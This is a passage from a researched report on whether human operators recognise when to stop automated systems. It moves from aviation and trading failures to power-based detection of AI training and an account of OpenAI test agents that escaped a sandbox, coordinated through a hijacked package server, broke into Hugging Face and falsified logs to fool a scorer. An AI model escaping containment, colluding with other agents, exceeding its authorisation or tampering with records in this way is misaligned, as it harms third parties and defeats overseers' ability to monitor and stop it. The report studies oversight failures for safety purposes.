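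Staff could see the harm but not which program was causing it, because the account collected positions from several sources. Technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading, and in one attempt to fix it they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers as well. Undoing the latest change makes sense when that change is at fault, but here the fault was in old code that the change had left behind on one server.

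Knight's staff could have stopped the losses by disconnecting SMARS from the market, even without finding the fault, much as reactor crews cool the core before they know what broke. But the SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The firm could easily have set a stop criterion, since one of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit.

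### A sign that nobody obeyed: Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris fell into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. According to *Accident on 1st June 2009 to the Airbus A330-203* (2012), a presentation by France's accident investigators, the BEA, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with less protection against stalling. The crew then destabilized the aircraft with their control inputs and did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. The captain had already left the cockpit, and two copilots were at the controls, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012).

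On Air France Flight 447, the copilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, and more than 70 times in total, according to AIN's *Air France 447 Probe Raises Questions about Stall Warning Ergonomics* (2012). The aircraft was descending at up to 11,000 feet per minute and meeting the air at an angle of 35 to 45 degrees. The crew had full authority over the aircraft and a little over four minutes between the loss of the autopilot and the impact, but they never lowered the nose long enough to recover.

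The crew did not respond to a correct sign, but some of their other information was misleading. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that guide the pilot to a pitch and bank, may have been directing the pilot to raise the nose. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) describes how investigators had to reconstruct what the bars showed because the flight recorder did not store it. The stall warning was also seriously flawed, because the aircraft's computers treated the angle measurements as invalid below 60 knots of measured airspeed and silenced the warning. It therefore stopped when the stall was deepest and could start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

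The airliner had separate airspeed instruments for each pilot as a safeguard, but they did not help much because the same ice affected more than one probe. The crew's training met the regulators' standards, but the copilots had not practiced flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. They had rules for stalls and for lost airspeed, but they were facing both problems for the first time, at night, over the ocean, in turbulence.

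### Why pilots continue unstable approaches

Airlines record whether each aircraft meets the criteria for a stabilized approach, so researchers can count how often crews ignore a warning sign, even when no accident follows. In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, their final report to the Flight Safety Foundation, Blajev and Curtis (2017) found that 3.5 to 4 percent of approaches are unstable, and that crews abandon the landing and go around in only about 3 percent of those cases. In 100,000 approaches, up to 4,000 would be unstable, and about 120 of those would end in a go-around.

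To find out why, a consultancy called the Presage Group surveyed 2,340 pilots around the world. It asked them to describe their most recent unstable approach or go-around in detail. Pilots who had experienced both within the past five years got one or the other at random, so any differences between the two groups reflect the situations and not the kind of pilot. The answers included these:

| | Pilots recalling a go-around | Pilots recalling a landing from an unstable approach |
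|---|---|---|
| The instability seemed risky or unmanageable (out of 6) | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| The aircraft was off its flight path | 70% | 49% |
| The weather was good enough to fly by sight | 73% | 85% |
| The runway was contaminated, for instance by water or ice | 12% | 6% |
| Influence of pressure from peers (out of 4) | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Influence of pressure from the company (out of 4) | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The pilots who landed mostly thought they could handle the situation. They said their own experience influenced the decision most, and they felt hardly any pressure from the company. Many considered the criteria unrealistic. Asked for their own limits, pilots typically wanted to be on the correct path by about 800 feet and thought they could still correct their speed and descent rate at about 500. Only 45 percent of the pilots who landed said their company reprimands pilots for continuing. Blajev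 and Curtis conclude that companies' responses give pilots no real disincentive to land from an unstable approach. Talk in the cockpit also mattered. Of the pilots who went around, 56 percent recalled somebody prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13 percent of those who landed.

Some of these pilots were probably right about the risk. They had better weather and drier runways than the pilots who went around, and they usually described the landing as normal. Go-arounds are also risky, and crews report that about one in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome. Blajev and Curtis accept that the existing criteria may call for go-arounds on approaches with very little risk. Their estimate that going around could prevent 54 percent of all accidents is rough. It multiplies the share of accidents that occur during approach and landing, 65 percent, by 83 percent, a figure from a study of aircraft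 running off runways.

Even so, a pilot who breaks the rule because she feels confident cannot easily tell when doing so is safe. The group that landed scored lower on noticing threats and on discussing problems with the other pilot, and in hindsight they leaned toward agreeing that they should not have landed. The data are self-reported and come only from pilots who survived. *Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts*, from the airline trade association IATA, lists an unstable approach as a contributing factor in 26 percent of approach and landing accidents between 2016 and 2020.

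A couple of airlines reported to the project that their crews go around nearly 100 percent of the time when they should. The low rate elsewhere therefore has more to do with how airlines manage the rule than with what pilots can do. Blajev and Curtis recommend that managers set a target and follow up on every unstable landing without punishing the crew. They expect the most from automatic callouts of unstable approaches, because pilots then have less to interpret and a junior copilot does not have to contradict a senior captain.

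### How far do visible signs help?

The three kinds of failure need different remedies, and most of the cases involved more than one:

| Failure | Where it happened | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading sign | The valve light at Three Mile Island; the stall warning that fell silent on Air France 447 | A sensor on the valve itself; a warning that continues at very low speed |
| No sign | FirstEnergy's frozen alarms; the source of Knight's orders | An alarm for the failure of the alarm system; a check that compares orders leaving the program with orders entering it |
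| Sign not obeyed | The stall warning while it sounded; unstable approaches; the calls to FirstEnergy | Practice, automatic callouts, and managers who follow up |

The argument against relying on facility staff assumes that reactors and aircraft give their operators recognizable signs. This is true of the failures that designers anticipated and turned into thresholds, such as the rise in pressure that tripped the reactor at Three Mile Island. It is much less true of what follows those failures, or of several faults at once. The four accidents are a biased sample, since investigators do not write reports about the many times a crew reads its instruments correctly. The landing data do not have that bias, and they show most crews continuing past a limit they know.

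These operators therefore differ less from a data center technician than it seems, but they do still differ. A reactor crew that misreads its instruments at least has instruments relevant to the danger, and engineers can improve them after an accident, as they did after 1979. The record does make it less likely that a new display alone would make the technician a safeguard. She would also need to trust the display, know what she must do in response, and work for managers who want her to do it.

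Of these cases, FirstEnergy and Knight most resemble an AI system, because in both, people depended on software whose state they could not see. FirstEnergy's restarted computer passed its diagnostics while the alarm program on it did nothing. The SEC's order describes no hardware fault at Knight, where the eighth server ran the old code as programmers had written it. A technician who checked either machine for power, heat and failed parts would probably have found nothing wrong. Knight's traders at least had a running total of the losses, but still took 45 minutes to stop them.

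## What can data center and power plant staff see of an AI system?

A technician in a hall of AI servers has much the same readings as someone checking Knight's eighth server would have had. They tell her a lot about the machines and very little about the software:

| Reading | What she uses it for | What it tells her about the workload |
|---|---|---|
| Power per rack | Keeping each circuit below its limit | Whether the machines are busy |
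| Air and chip temperatures | Finding failed fans and blocked airflow | Whether the machines have been busy for the past few minutes |
| Coolant flow, pressure and temperature | Finding leaks and failing pumps | How much heat the machines give off |
| Hardware faults | Replacing memory, chips and power supplies | Nothing, unless a fault stops the job |
| Link status | Finding broken cables and switches | Whether a machine is connected, and sometimes how much data it moves |

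The power a rack draws gives a technician a hint about its use. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 800 owners and operators for the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*. (The Uptime Institute certifies data centers.) They found that racks most often draw 4 or 5 kilowatts. About one respondent in seven now has a rack of 50 kilowatts or more, and these racks are mainly used for AI training and high-performance computing, such as scientific simulation. So a technician looking after a 100-kilowatt rack can guess what sort of customer it serves, but not what the customer is doing.

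Some buildings don't collect these readings continuously. Data Centre & Network News' *Fluke warns AI boom exposes 'confidence crisis'* (2026) reports a survey of more than 150 professionals at a London trade show. Only 28 percent had real-time or predictive monitoring of critical systems such as power, cooling and networks, and 22 percent fully trusted that their test data reflected real conditions. Fluke, which ran the survey, sells measuring instruments, and Donnellan and colleagues found operators mostly confident in their data, so the problem may be smaller than Fluke's figures suggest.

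Power staff see the whole site as one load. Their screens show how many megawatts it draws, the voltage where it connects to the grid, and which lines and breakers are in service. Power plant operators usually see even less, because most plants feed a shared grid.

A large training run can still show up in a site's power use. It keeps thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing) working in sync. About once a second, they stop computing to exchange results, and their power drops by about 30 percent. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites published measurements for these figures. If one run drew 100 megawatts at its peak, the site's load would fall by about 30 megawatts and rise again about every second. Data center and grid operators treat these swings as an engineering problem. A grid operator might ask the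 data center for a smoother load, but the swings would give her no reason to ask what the model is for.

### Why staff see no more

Cloud companies deliberately keep facility staff away from the software. Microsoft has separate teams for physical operations, which cover the buildings and equipment, and logical operations, which cover the software. Its technicians install, repair and replace equipment. They may handle customers' storage drives, but Microsoft encrypts the data on the drives and the technicians have no access to the keys. With some exceptions, Microsoft also encrypts the traffic on the network they repair. Technicians who have to log in to a Microsoft online system get access only for the operations they need to perform.

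Platform engineers can't freely look at customers' work either. By default, Microsoft's engineers have no standing access to customers' content. An engineer who has to fix something requests temporary access for that task, and Microsoft logs the request. For some services, customers can require their own approval too. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says its staff have no technical means of reaching customer data in several core services, including EC2, which rents out computers. It also says there is no master key that lets one service reach a customer's resources in another without the customer's implicit authorization. Anyone who wants to enter an AWS data center must specify which layer of the building they need and for how long. These are the companies' own descriptions, and both have an interest in reassuring customers.

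Encrypting drives and cables leaves a gap, because a processor normally has to decrypt data in order to work on it. Someone who controls the server could then read the data from memory. Confidential computing closes most of this gap by using hardware to shut out even the software that manages the server. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, it works roughly like this:

1. The customer's program runs in a virtual machine, and the server's main processor keeps that machine's memory encrypted.
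2. The GPU sends a report on its firmware and settings, signed with a key that NVIDIA built into the chip. The customer's software checks the report before it releases any data.
3. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a temporary key and encrypt what passes between them.
4. The GPU decrypts the data internally and blocks attempts to read its protected memory from outside.

A platform engineer with full control of the server would then see that a job was running, which customer was paying for it and how long it had lasted. She could not read the prompts, the answers or the model's weights.

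Without these measures to protect people, a technician who could read an agent's instructions could probably also read the medical records on the next rack, and a spy hired as a technician could copy a model's weights. The fourth step of the argument is that the physical layer gives staff no visible signs about an AI system. Customers want this and pay for it. An AI developer that runs its own data center has no outside customer to protect, but it has just as much reason to keep its weights away from everyone who can walk up to a server.

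### What power readings can reveal

Encryption doesn't hide the physical effects of a computation. To train a model, a GPU runs it forward to produce an output, runs a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change, and then updates the parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Inference needs only the forward pass, so training takes about three times as much energy for the same amount of text. The update is also recognizable because the chip is mostly moving data, which makes its power drop briefly and deeply.

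Several researchers have used these differences to identify workloads from outside. They designed their methods for inspectors rather than technicians on shift, because they want to help governments check whether a company is keeping to an agreement on AI training.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200, a GPU for data centers, and took 10 million readings a second. They ran seventeen AI models, each in inference and in three kinds of training, and twenty-five other workloads, including an idle chip. Ten five-second recordings of each gave 930 traces. Their software first separates AI from non-AI work, and then training from inference. It identified the right class 97 percent of the time on models that were new to it. Guessing "training" every time would have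 been right 55 percent of the time, since 510 of the traces were of training.

This is a strong result for five seconds of electrical current measurements, but it comes from one chip in a laboratory. In practice, an inspector would need access to the hardware and would probably have to be on site continuously. Facility staff already have that access, but nobody has given them the probe or the software.

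Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine measurements that NVIDIA's chips already report, so they needed no probe. Anyone with the right access to the server can collect these measurements once a second. They include power draw, temperature, how busy the chip is, how much memory is in use and how much data enters and leaves. Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 recordings on nine models of GPU, from a laptop chip to data center hardware, and built a classifier that separated ML training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy.

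The classifier also mistook other work for training about 3 percent of the time. If that rate held in a hall of 10,000 GPUs that only served users, about 300 of them would look like training at any moment. A cloud company could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more real training. The nine measurements include power and temperature, the same kind of data a technician sees on a screen. But software on the server provides the measurements, so platform engineers would normally collect them.

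Kimpson, Baker and Graham moved the measurement out to the meter for the whole building, where the load of many jobs runs together. They look for the once-a-second rhythm of training. This rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so their method has to follow it. They cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames, measure how strongly the load oscillates at each frequency in each frame, and search for the best path from frame to frame:

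V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

Here N is the number of frames, and kⱼ is the path's frequency in frame j, counted in small steps. L is the strength of the oscillation at that frequency relative to the typical level in the same frame, on a logarithmic scale. The constant λ, set to 1, is the penalty for each step the path moves between frames. A steady or slowly drifting rhythm scores high. Inference scores low because servers constantly add and remove users' requests, so no steady rhythm forms. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

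In these tests, the method detected at least 96 percent of ordinary training runs in a five-minute window, with a false alarm in 1 percent of windows. A day has 288 such windows, so testing each one separately would produce about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined a whole day's windows into a single test, which had a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent.

However, all the building-level data came from a simulation, because companies keep real measurements private. The training part of the simulation is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against a real building.

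The method would also need faster meters than many staff have. It worked when the meter took at least two readings a second. At one reading a second, it detected only 33 percent of the training runs, and at one every two seconds it was no better than chance. Grid control systems typically collect a reading every few seconds, so power staff could not apply the method to the data they already have.

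*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a different method, which requires no examples of forbidden work. The operator declares what a GPU will do, and an inspector records its supply current during that work. Software then raises an alarm whenever the current stops resembling the recordings. Kimpson tested this on one H200 running a small model, where the declared work was generating text, reading prompts and idling. During a day of testing, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of undeclared training that Kimpson counted, with a median delay of three seconds.

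The detector raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was active for only 28 minutes of that time, so the low count is weak evidence that false alarms are rare. For text generation alone, the data are compatible with a rate of up to about six false alarms an hour.

The monitor can also fail without anyone noticing. It needs one set of recordings to learn what declared work looks like and another to set the alarm level. In one test, Kimpson left idling and prompt reading out of the first set but kept idling in the second. The idle recordings then scored as so unusual that they raised the alarm level from 0.629 to 0.786. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work, much like the frozen alarm program at FirstEnergy. Kimpson recommends regularly testing such monitors with work known to be training. The faulty monitor flagged only 0.17 percent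 of that work.

Operators who disguise training can lower the detection rates of some of these methods, to below 50% in the hardest cases, but this usually makes the training slower or less efficient.

Even if these methods worked perfectly, they would identify the type of computation, not its purpose. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier can detect whether a GPU is training a model, but not whether that model will design medicines or weapons. Rahman and Tajdari count this as an advantage, since customers would object to a monitor that read their data. The method that uses building meters detects a regular schedule, so other programs with a similar rhythm can set it off, including some large batches of inference. An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the work differs from what was declared. The monitor flagged non-AI work, such as plain matrix multiplication, as readily as training,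 and it also flagged a training run that discarded every update and left the model unchanged.

Physical signals can sometimes reveal more than the class of work. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers recovered a model's design and weights from such signals. Other researchers reconstructed users' text from the way some models divide their work among internal parts. So it is possible to learn the content of an AI system's work from outside. But this takes specialized attacks on the privacy that cloud companies try to protect. A technician's screen shows nothing like the recovered text, which someone would still have to read and judge.

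### Two jobs that look alike

Suppose two customers rent identical eight-GPU servers and run the same 70-billion-parameter model for an hour. One job drafts letters for an insurance company, and the other runs agents that are breaking into a company's network. Each job reads 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes 4 million, in requests of the same lengths.

A model of this kind does roughly two calculations per parameter for each token, or 140 billion. The number is the same whether the token belongs to a greeting or to a stolen password. Each job therefore needs about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ calculations in the hour, and the readings compare like this:

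| Reading | Could the purpose change it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy | No | Both jobs do the same calculations on the same hardware |
| Average temperature and coolant heat | No | They follow the energy |
| Memory in use | No | The model and the lengths of the requests are the same |
| Hardware faults | No | Parts fail for physical reasons |
| Power from second to second | Yes | Agents may pause while they wait for another computer to answer |
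| Network traffic | Yes | Agents may contact many outside addresses, while letters go back to one customer |

The power pattern could differ because reading and writing load a GPU differently. The chip's calculation speed limits how fast it reads a prompt, while the speed of fetching data from memory limits how fast it writes. In Kimpson's tests, a monitor with no recordings of prompt reading flagged all of it as undeclared. If the insurance job read its files at the start of the hour and then wrote all its letters, while the agents read and wrote in short turns, a sensitive probe could tell the two servers apart. Much of this difference would blur on a server that handled many requests at once.

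Even if these two jobs had different power patterns, the difference would not be a sign of intrusion, because harmless programs can also work in short turns and wait for other computers. An agent that books flights does this, and so would an insurance program that looked up each customer's records before writing. To recognize an intrusion from the power pattern, a technician would need a pattern that intrusions have and other agent work lacks, and none of these studies tested for one.

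Network traffic is more promising, but facility staff see little of it. Each job sends and receives about 100 megabytes of text in an hour, roughly two millionths of what a 100-gigabit link can carry, so it would hardly register on a display of total traffic. The agents' tools may also run on a machine in another building, and the connections to the target would then leave from there. Network engineers at the cloud company could see which addresses that machine contacted, even if encryption hid the content. Repeated connections to thousands of machines at one company would be a good reason to investigate.

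But companies also hire people to break into their networks to find weaknesses. A hired tester's agents could run the same model, send the same commands and contact the same addresses as an attacker's. The only difference would be the target's permission, which no instrument in the building measures.

### When the readings would show something

Facility staff would have a much better chance of recognizing that an AI system should be stopped if it did something physically unusual. Three kinds of change could be visible to them.

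Undeclared training has the most evidence behind it. If a company said that a hall would only serve users, the methods above could show that somebody was training a model there. That somebody could be the company itself or an agent acting without permission.

Unexplained load is easier to notice because staff don't need a classifier to spot it. A technician can see that a rack is drawing 80 kilowatts when it is scheduled to be off for maintenance or while waiting for a new customer. Criminals already hijack computers to produce cryptocurrency, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite work that detects this from magnetic signals. An AI system that copied itself to spare machines would also have to use power there. Staff could check a shutdown the same way, since a rack that stays at full power after its job has supposedly been stopped is still doing something.

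Large transfers of data could also stand out. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and sending it out would fill a 10-gigabit link for more than 13 minutes. The model is about ten thousand times as much data as the text of the insurance job, and a display of traffic per link would show the transfer clearly. But ordinary backups and software updates can be just as large.

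In each of these cases, staff have to know what is supposed to be happening. A technician in a commercial data center usually doesn't, because customers start and stop jobs at will, and the company's software may move work without her knowledge, as Google's does automatically. Kimpson proposes an agreement requiring the operator to declare every workload, so that any undeclared workload is an anomaly by definition. He compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but does not by itself prove a violation.

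This would give facility staff something close to a reactor's setpoint. The method suits a building that does a few kinds of work for one company. A public cloud runs many kinds of programs, and Kimpson did not test how well the method works with a long list of declared work. The agents in the two-jobs example would also pass, because the customer had declared inference and was running it.

### When AI runs the building

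Staff may also come to depend on AI for the readings themselves. Uptime Institute (2026) surveyed data center suppliers and found that some already build AI features into their products, while others are developing them. For 2026, the institute predicted that AI-driven automation in data centers would move gradually from trials into daily operation, with humans remaining in the loop for now.

Data center operators have become more cautious about letting AI make operational decisions. Uptime's surveys used to ask whether they would trust an adequately trained AI to do so. FOSS Force reports that 76 percent said yes in 2022, 64 percent in 2023, and 58 percent in a later survey. In the 2026 survey, 52 percent thought AI improved a facility's efficiency, down from 58 percent the year before (Techstrong IT, 2026).

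Operators' trust in AI depends heavily on the task. Uptime Institute reported from its 2025 survey that most operators would trust AI to analyze sensor data, prioritize alarms and suggest maintenance, but not to decide on equipment settings or configuration. Donnellan and colleagues similarly found in 2026 that operators trust AI most for uses they consider low-risk, such as analyzing sensor data.

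Software that can change the cooling deserves the most concern, since a mistake there can damage equipment within minutes. Software that ranks alarms also poses a risk, because it determines what staff look at first. A good ranking might have helped the operators at Three Mile Island, but ranking alarms badly could mislead staff as much as FirstEnergy's silent alarms did. If an AI system wrongly put a real warning at the bottom of the list, a technician could miss it even though the correct reading was on her screen.

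The risk is greater if the same AI system controls the cooling and summarizes the cooling's condition for staff. A fault in that system could then overheat a hall and also keep staff from noticing. A data center could keep thermometers and alarms that work independently of the AI system, like a reactor's separate protection channels. Many have simple overheating alarms of this kind.

Staff also need enough practice to notice when a summary is wrong. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) describes concerns that people who rely on AI tools will lose their skills. In the 2026 survey, 40 percent of operators named fewer human errors as a potential benefit of AI, down 11 percentage points from 2025.

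## Have AI developers' own staff recognized when to stop a system?

An AI developer's responders can see what an agent wrote and did, and they have the authority to end its run. If they still fail to recognize when to stop a system, facility staff, who see only the hardware, will probably do worse.

The best-documented case is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the break-in. In August, OpenAI published a technical report that includes a record of what its staff noticed and decided. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a separate examination of the agents' logs, done for METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI.

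The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. It also switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. But the agents all fetched software from the same internal package server, and they found ways to use it to exchange messages and reach the internet.

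### Late May: notes between agents

Agents began misusing the package server during training runs two months before the break-in. On May 12, an agent needed a file about proteins but could not reach it, so it left a note on the server asking other agents to upload the file. The next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. They used the ordinary credentials OpenAI had given them.

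By May 26, agents had exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI does not say how the team interpreted this or whom it told. Agents kept using the server in these ways through June.

The notes alone were probably not a good reason to stop a run. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, so a request for a file could have looked like clumsy teamwork. The internet access was a much better reason, because OpenAI had forbidden it in those runs and a person could see that an agent had broken that rule without understanding why it had done so. OpenAI could have made internet access a stop criterion.

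### June 27: an alert that staff investigated

On the evening of June 26 (all times are UTC), agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to the package server. The next day, a security tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones answer. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the package server as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

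Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this alert among several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. Staff did notice this one. The tool worked, and the responders identified the right test and correctly described much of what its agents were doing. They apparently had not yet discovered the administrator access, which responders found on July 5, but they knew a good deal about the agents and could have ended the run.

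OpenAI does not give the on-call staff's reasons. They may have taken the port sweep as a sign that the test was running normally, since a test of hacking skill makes agents probe other machines. But each agent's task was to attack its target through one particular flaw. The task did not call for a message board or a route into the rest of OpenAI's network, and the responders had found both. Those findings would have justified a stop, and if the stop had been a mistake, OpenAI would have lost little more than the time and computing power to repeat a test.

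### July 4: an outage

The agents sent so much traffic to the package server that it became unavailable late on July 4. This outage was the closest thing before the break-in to a symptom that facility staff deal with, because a machine people relied on had stopped working.

OpenAI seems to have treated the outage as a reliability fault at first. A monitoring system raised an alert on July 5, and responders were restoring the service when they noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident. Restoring the service first was reasonable, since servers often fail under heavy load for harmless reasons. A technician would probably have checked the hardware, found nothing wrong and left the rest to the software team. The responders learned more because they could inspect the server's accounts and settings. They found a user that nobody at OpenAI had authorized, along with added scripts that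 could run commands, and concluded that someone or something had taken over the server as an administrator.

Once they recognized this, they acted quickly. They took the server offline the same day, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They brought a rebuilt server online early on July 6, blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI paused some evaluations during this work and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

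In responding, OpenAI treated the problem as a server flaw it could fix and paid less attention to the agents that had gone looking for the flaw. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not know at the time about the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. But an internal team had seen the board in May, and on-call staff had learned of it on June 27. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, OpenAI had the relevant facts but did not combine them, in this case because different people knew different parts.

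The server takeover was a strong reason to keep the tests stopped until somebody had assessed whether agents with the same tasks would look for another way out. Instead, OpenAI restarted ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents, according to Wijk and colleagues. The earliest run in their data began at about 21:00 on July 7, and agents were on the internet again by 00:06 on July 8.

### July 8 to 20: the break-in and its discovery

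The agents built a new message board on July 8. On July 10, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials online and shared them on the board. By 04:38 on July 11, agents had gotten one of Hugging Face's servers to reveal internal data, and by 16:07 they were running their own commands there. Less than 13 hours after they began running commands on one machine, they had administrator access across several groups of machines. They eventually ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

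OpenAI's timeline lists no alert to its staff during those days. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that the company's monitoring was inadequate because it failed to warn the researchers running the test.

At about 01:30 on July 12, in the middle of the attack, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. This was apparently not because anyone had noticed the attack. Wijk and colleagues do not know the cause, but they think something outside the agents probably shut them down, since the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. The remaining agents continued until Hugging Face cut them off on July 13.

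Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, without knowing who was behind it. It described a swarm of AI agents that worked from many short-lived sandboxes and seemed to use software built for security research. OpenAI was running a large security test with agents in sandboxes, so this description was a clue. But when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, it was as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its own data. Searching its logs for Hugging Face's name would have been a sensible precaution by then, although this is much more obvious in hindsight. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI noticed only after the threat was contained and the FBI had been alerted.

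OpenAI finally discovered what was happening through an alert about its own systems. At 12:03 on July 19, the security tool flagged unusual use of accounts connected with the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself, took control of the machine beneath the package server, and created a new administrator account.

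On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face was already investigating the same incident. It had replaced two of those credentials after finding that an attacker had taken them, and it had come across the name of OpenAI's package server.

OpenAI took even longer to find everything it needed to stop. By July 23, it believed it had shut down all work involving the family of experimental models behind most of the attack, but it found another version still running on July 29.

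The alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came on weekends. OpenAI does not say whether this affected its response, but it may have been harder to reach people who could have connected the alerts.

### What could a reader of the logs have known?

Anyone who had read the right few lines of the agents' logs would have had ample reason to stop the agents. Wijk and colleagues had access to about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded each agent's actions and written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the main message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

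The agents often wrote that they were exceeding their instructions. One noted that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's computers). Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent decided not to join the attack because the attack was malicious. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human, and no agent did so.

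The tasks that agents discussed on the message board were a simpler warning sign. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 are probably impossible. They made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. A rule that ended long, unsuccessful runs on these tasks might have stopped many of the agents involved without anyone having to read their reasoning.

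No one could realistically have read the logs in full. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, and a million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Even if the transcripts averaged only a million tokens each, one person would need more than 30 working years to read them all. The messages were also hard to follow. The main board's first message, for example, was a request for ideas about a task, written as a string of abbreviations joined by underscores.

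Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. This made the investigation possible, but the AI made mistakes that they sometimes took a while to notice. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and the AI's summary did not make the deception clear. A responder who relied on such summaries during an incident could miss a good reason to stop the system.

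Some of the logs were also wrong. The agents believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, so they looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, all apparently small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they are about different logs. The agents showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning text, so it was the most useful evidence of what they were trying to do. A model that learned to disguise its reasoning would be much harder to catch this way.

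The investigators and OpenAI still explain the attack somewhat differently. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think most of them wanted to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it, since they had already found a way to produce correct answers. Stopping the test on July 11 did not require settling this question, because on either account the agents had left their sandbox and were breaking into another company.

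OpenAI has since deployed chain-of-thought monitoring, which automatically checks agents' reasoning text, and says it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is believable, given how openly the agents wrote. But responders received an alert on June 27 and let the run continue, so an earlier alert would have helped only if its recipients had treated it as a reason to stop.

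### How quickly have others recognized a problem?

Hugging Face recognized the same attack about a week before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses AI to sort through its security data, and that several signals together revealed the break-in. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the attackers' last recorded action came at 14:14 on July 13, about two and a half days after the first server revealed internal data. The security team had cut the attackers' network access by then.

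Hugging Face recognized that it should stop the agents without knowing whose they were or which model they ran on. It cut them off, closed the security holes they had used and replaced the stolen credentials. Its decision was easier than OpenAI's. No outsider had permission to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, so any such command was a reason to act. OpenAI's staff were running a hacking test, so they had to decide when the hacking had gone too far.

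Even so, the agents spent most of a weekend inside Hugging Face's systems. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests its staff could have acted sooner. Hugging Face could only shut the agents out of its own systems, and ExploitGym runs were still active at OpenAI six days later.

Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both said, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's July 30 disclosure covered misconfigured tests going back to April.

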